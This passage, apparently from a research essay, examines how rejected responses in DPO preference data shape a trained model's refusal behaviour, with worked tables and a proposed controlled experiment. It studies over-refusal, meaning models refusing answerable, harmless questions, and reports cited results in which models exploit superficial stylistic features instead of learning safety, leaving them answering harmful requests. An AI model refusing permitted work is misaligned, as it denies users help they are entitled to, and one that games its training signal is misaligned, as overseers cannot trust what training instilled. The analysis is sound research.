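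The experiment doesn't show what kind of responses the outliers were. On ordinary instructions, they could be garbled text, badly wrong answers or refusals. If refusals are more common at the bottom of the distribution, choosing rejected responses from higher up changes their type as well as their quality, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

### Quality and type are different variables

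A refusal and a wrong answer can be equally poor responses to an answerable question, and a reward model might give them the same score. Using one instead of the other as the rejected response changes which behaviour training penalises, even if the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses stays the same.

The argument from Pan and colleagues doesn't settle this case, as a small example shows. The argument seems to apply here too because good preference data rarely contain either type as the chosen response to an answerable question. But suppose a model refuses answerable questions 40% of the time, and two datasets have the same chosen responses but different rejected ones. The table applies the formula for the best model with $\beta = 1$, and all figures are percentages.

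| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Chosen responses, both datasets | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Rejected responses, mostly wrong answers | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Resulting model | 94.4 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Rejected responses, mostly refusals | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Resulting model | 96.6 | 2.7 | 0.7 |

Changing the rejected responses shifts the share of correct answers by only two percentage points, so an accuracy benchmark would show little effect, but the refusal rate differs nearly eightfold. Most of the improvement comes from the chosen responses, as Pan and colleagues would predict, but the rejected responses determine whether the remaining failures are mostly refusals or wrong answers.

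With $\beta$ at 0.1, the formula would give almost 100% correct answers for both datasets. Any difference in refusals would then have to appear during training, before the model gets close to that limit.

Pan et al. and Xiao et al. both varied the reward scores of responses, not the types of response, and neither measured over-refusal. Their benchmarks are also poorly suited to detecting it. For example, the version of TruthfulQA that Pan et al. used scores the probabilities a model gives to supplied answers, so a model could do well on questions it would refuse in conversation. Their results are good evidence about general quality, but they don't show that using refusals as rejected responses has no effect on refusal rates.

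### Surface differences between chosen and rejected responses

DPO can also lower its loss by exploiting any consistent difference between the chosen and rejected responses, even one unrelated to the behaviour a developer wants. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this happens in safety training when different models write the two responses.

Wang and colleagues trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on pairs of chosen and rejected responses to 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. In one version, the model being trained wrote several responses, and a reward model picked the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. In another, GPT-4o wrote the chosen response and the model being trained wrote the rejected one. They then gave each trained model 100 harmful requests and counted the replies that a judge gave the highest harmfulness score.

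| Model | Both responses its own (%) | GPT-4o response chosen, own rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10 | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 56 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 1 | 30 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3 | 52 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 27 | 66 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 29 | 66 |

With the GPT-4o pairs, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, but the models remained unsafe. A simple linear classifier could separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned superficial features, such as style, instead of safety. The safest models came from data that was moderately easy to separate, since the responses in a pair can also be too similar to provide a clear signal.

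However, they couldn't identify the features. In a related dataset where the chosen responses were the ones humans preferred, the rate of harmful replies was 51%. The rate was 49% after they matched the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, 60% after they removed formatting differences, and 53% after they matched the responses for relevance.

Another possible explanation is that training against correct refusals made the models less safe, which could happen without any stylistic shortcut. In the GPT-4o pairs, the model's own response was always rejected, even if it was a correct refusal. The models had already had SFT on 50,000 safety examples, so some of the rejected responses were probably correct refusals. Removing those pairs and training again could test this explanation.

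These results also suggest that chosen responses from a stronger model don't always make the trained model safer. GPT-4o is stronger than any of the six models, but using its responses as the chosen ones led to worse safety. Scores on general benchmarks were similar for both kinds of data, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem.

#### When every rejected refusal uses the same template

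Rejected refusals are especially easy to separate from the chosen responses if they all use the same template. If they all read "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", the model can satisfy every pair by making that one sentence unlikely. It can do this without changing how the sentence begins, because lowering the probability of any later word also lowers the probability of the whole sentence. The model could then still refuse harmless requests with different wording, which string matching might miss.

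The risk should be lower if the rejected sentence is also the chosen response to other prompts. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a fixed statement of ignorance was chosen for unknown questions and rejected for known ones. The wording alone doesn't determine which response is preferred, so the model has to use the question.

The risk should be highest when the rejected responses to harmless prompts are canned apologies and the chosen responses to harmful prompts are detailed refusals. The model could then satisfy both sets of pairs by replacing canned apologies with detailed refusals on both kinds of prompt. POROver partly fits this description because GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses to harmful prompts. But the model had already trained on GPT-4o's responses, so the rejected and chosen refusals were probably similar in style.

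### A design that would separate the two sides

A direct test would vary only the type of rejected response. An experimenter would start with a model that clearly over-refuses and collect a good answer, a wrong answer and a refusal for each answerable prompt. They would then train several copies of the model on the same prompts and the same number of pairs, always using the good answers as the chosen responses. Refusals would make up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each copy's rejected responses, and the rest would be wrong answers.

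All the copies would also need to train on the same preference pairs for prompts they should refuse, with refusals as the chosen responses. Otherwise, they might all stop refusing, leaving no difference in refusal rates to compare.

The competing claims predict different results:

| Claim | Over-refusal as the share of rejected refusals rises |
|---|---|
| Only the chosen responses matter | stays the same |
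| Rejecting refusals teaches the model to answer | falls |
| Rejecting refusals causes over-refusal | rises |

The refusals and wrong answers should have similar reward scores, lengths and probabilities under the reference model, or a difference in quality could look like an effect of response type. Repeating the experiment with one refusal template and then with varied wordings would test whether the model is learning only surface features. A judge model should identify the refusals, and the experimenter should also measure accuracy and correct refusals. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-refusal from 20% to 15%, at the usual 5% significance level, would require roughly 900 test prompts per model copy. Each mix would also need several training runs, because results can vary between runs on the same data.

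Existing experiments have parts of this design. Pan and colleagues fixed the prompts and chosen responses, but varied the quality of the rejected responses rather than their type. Li and colleagues compared refusal sources by varying the chosen refusals, not the rejected responses. The wrong-answer ablation in *Divide-Then-Align* changed the mix of rejected types, but it also weakened the training toward correct abstention.

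The models from the quality experiments could provide some evidence without new training. If the researchers still have them, they could measure each model's over-refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard and have a judge model count the refusals among the rejected responses in that model's training data. This would show whether models with similar benchmark scores can have very different over-refusal rates, but it wouldn't replace the controlled experiment, because the type and quality of the rejected responses would still vary together.
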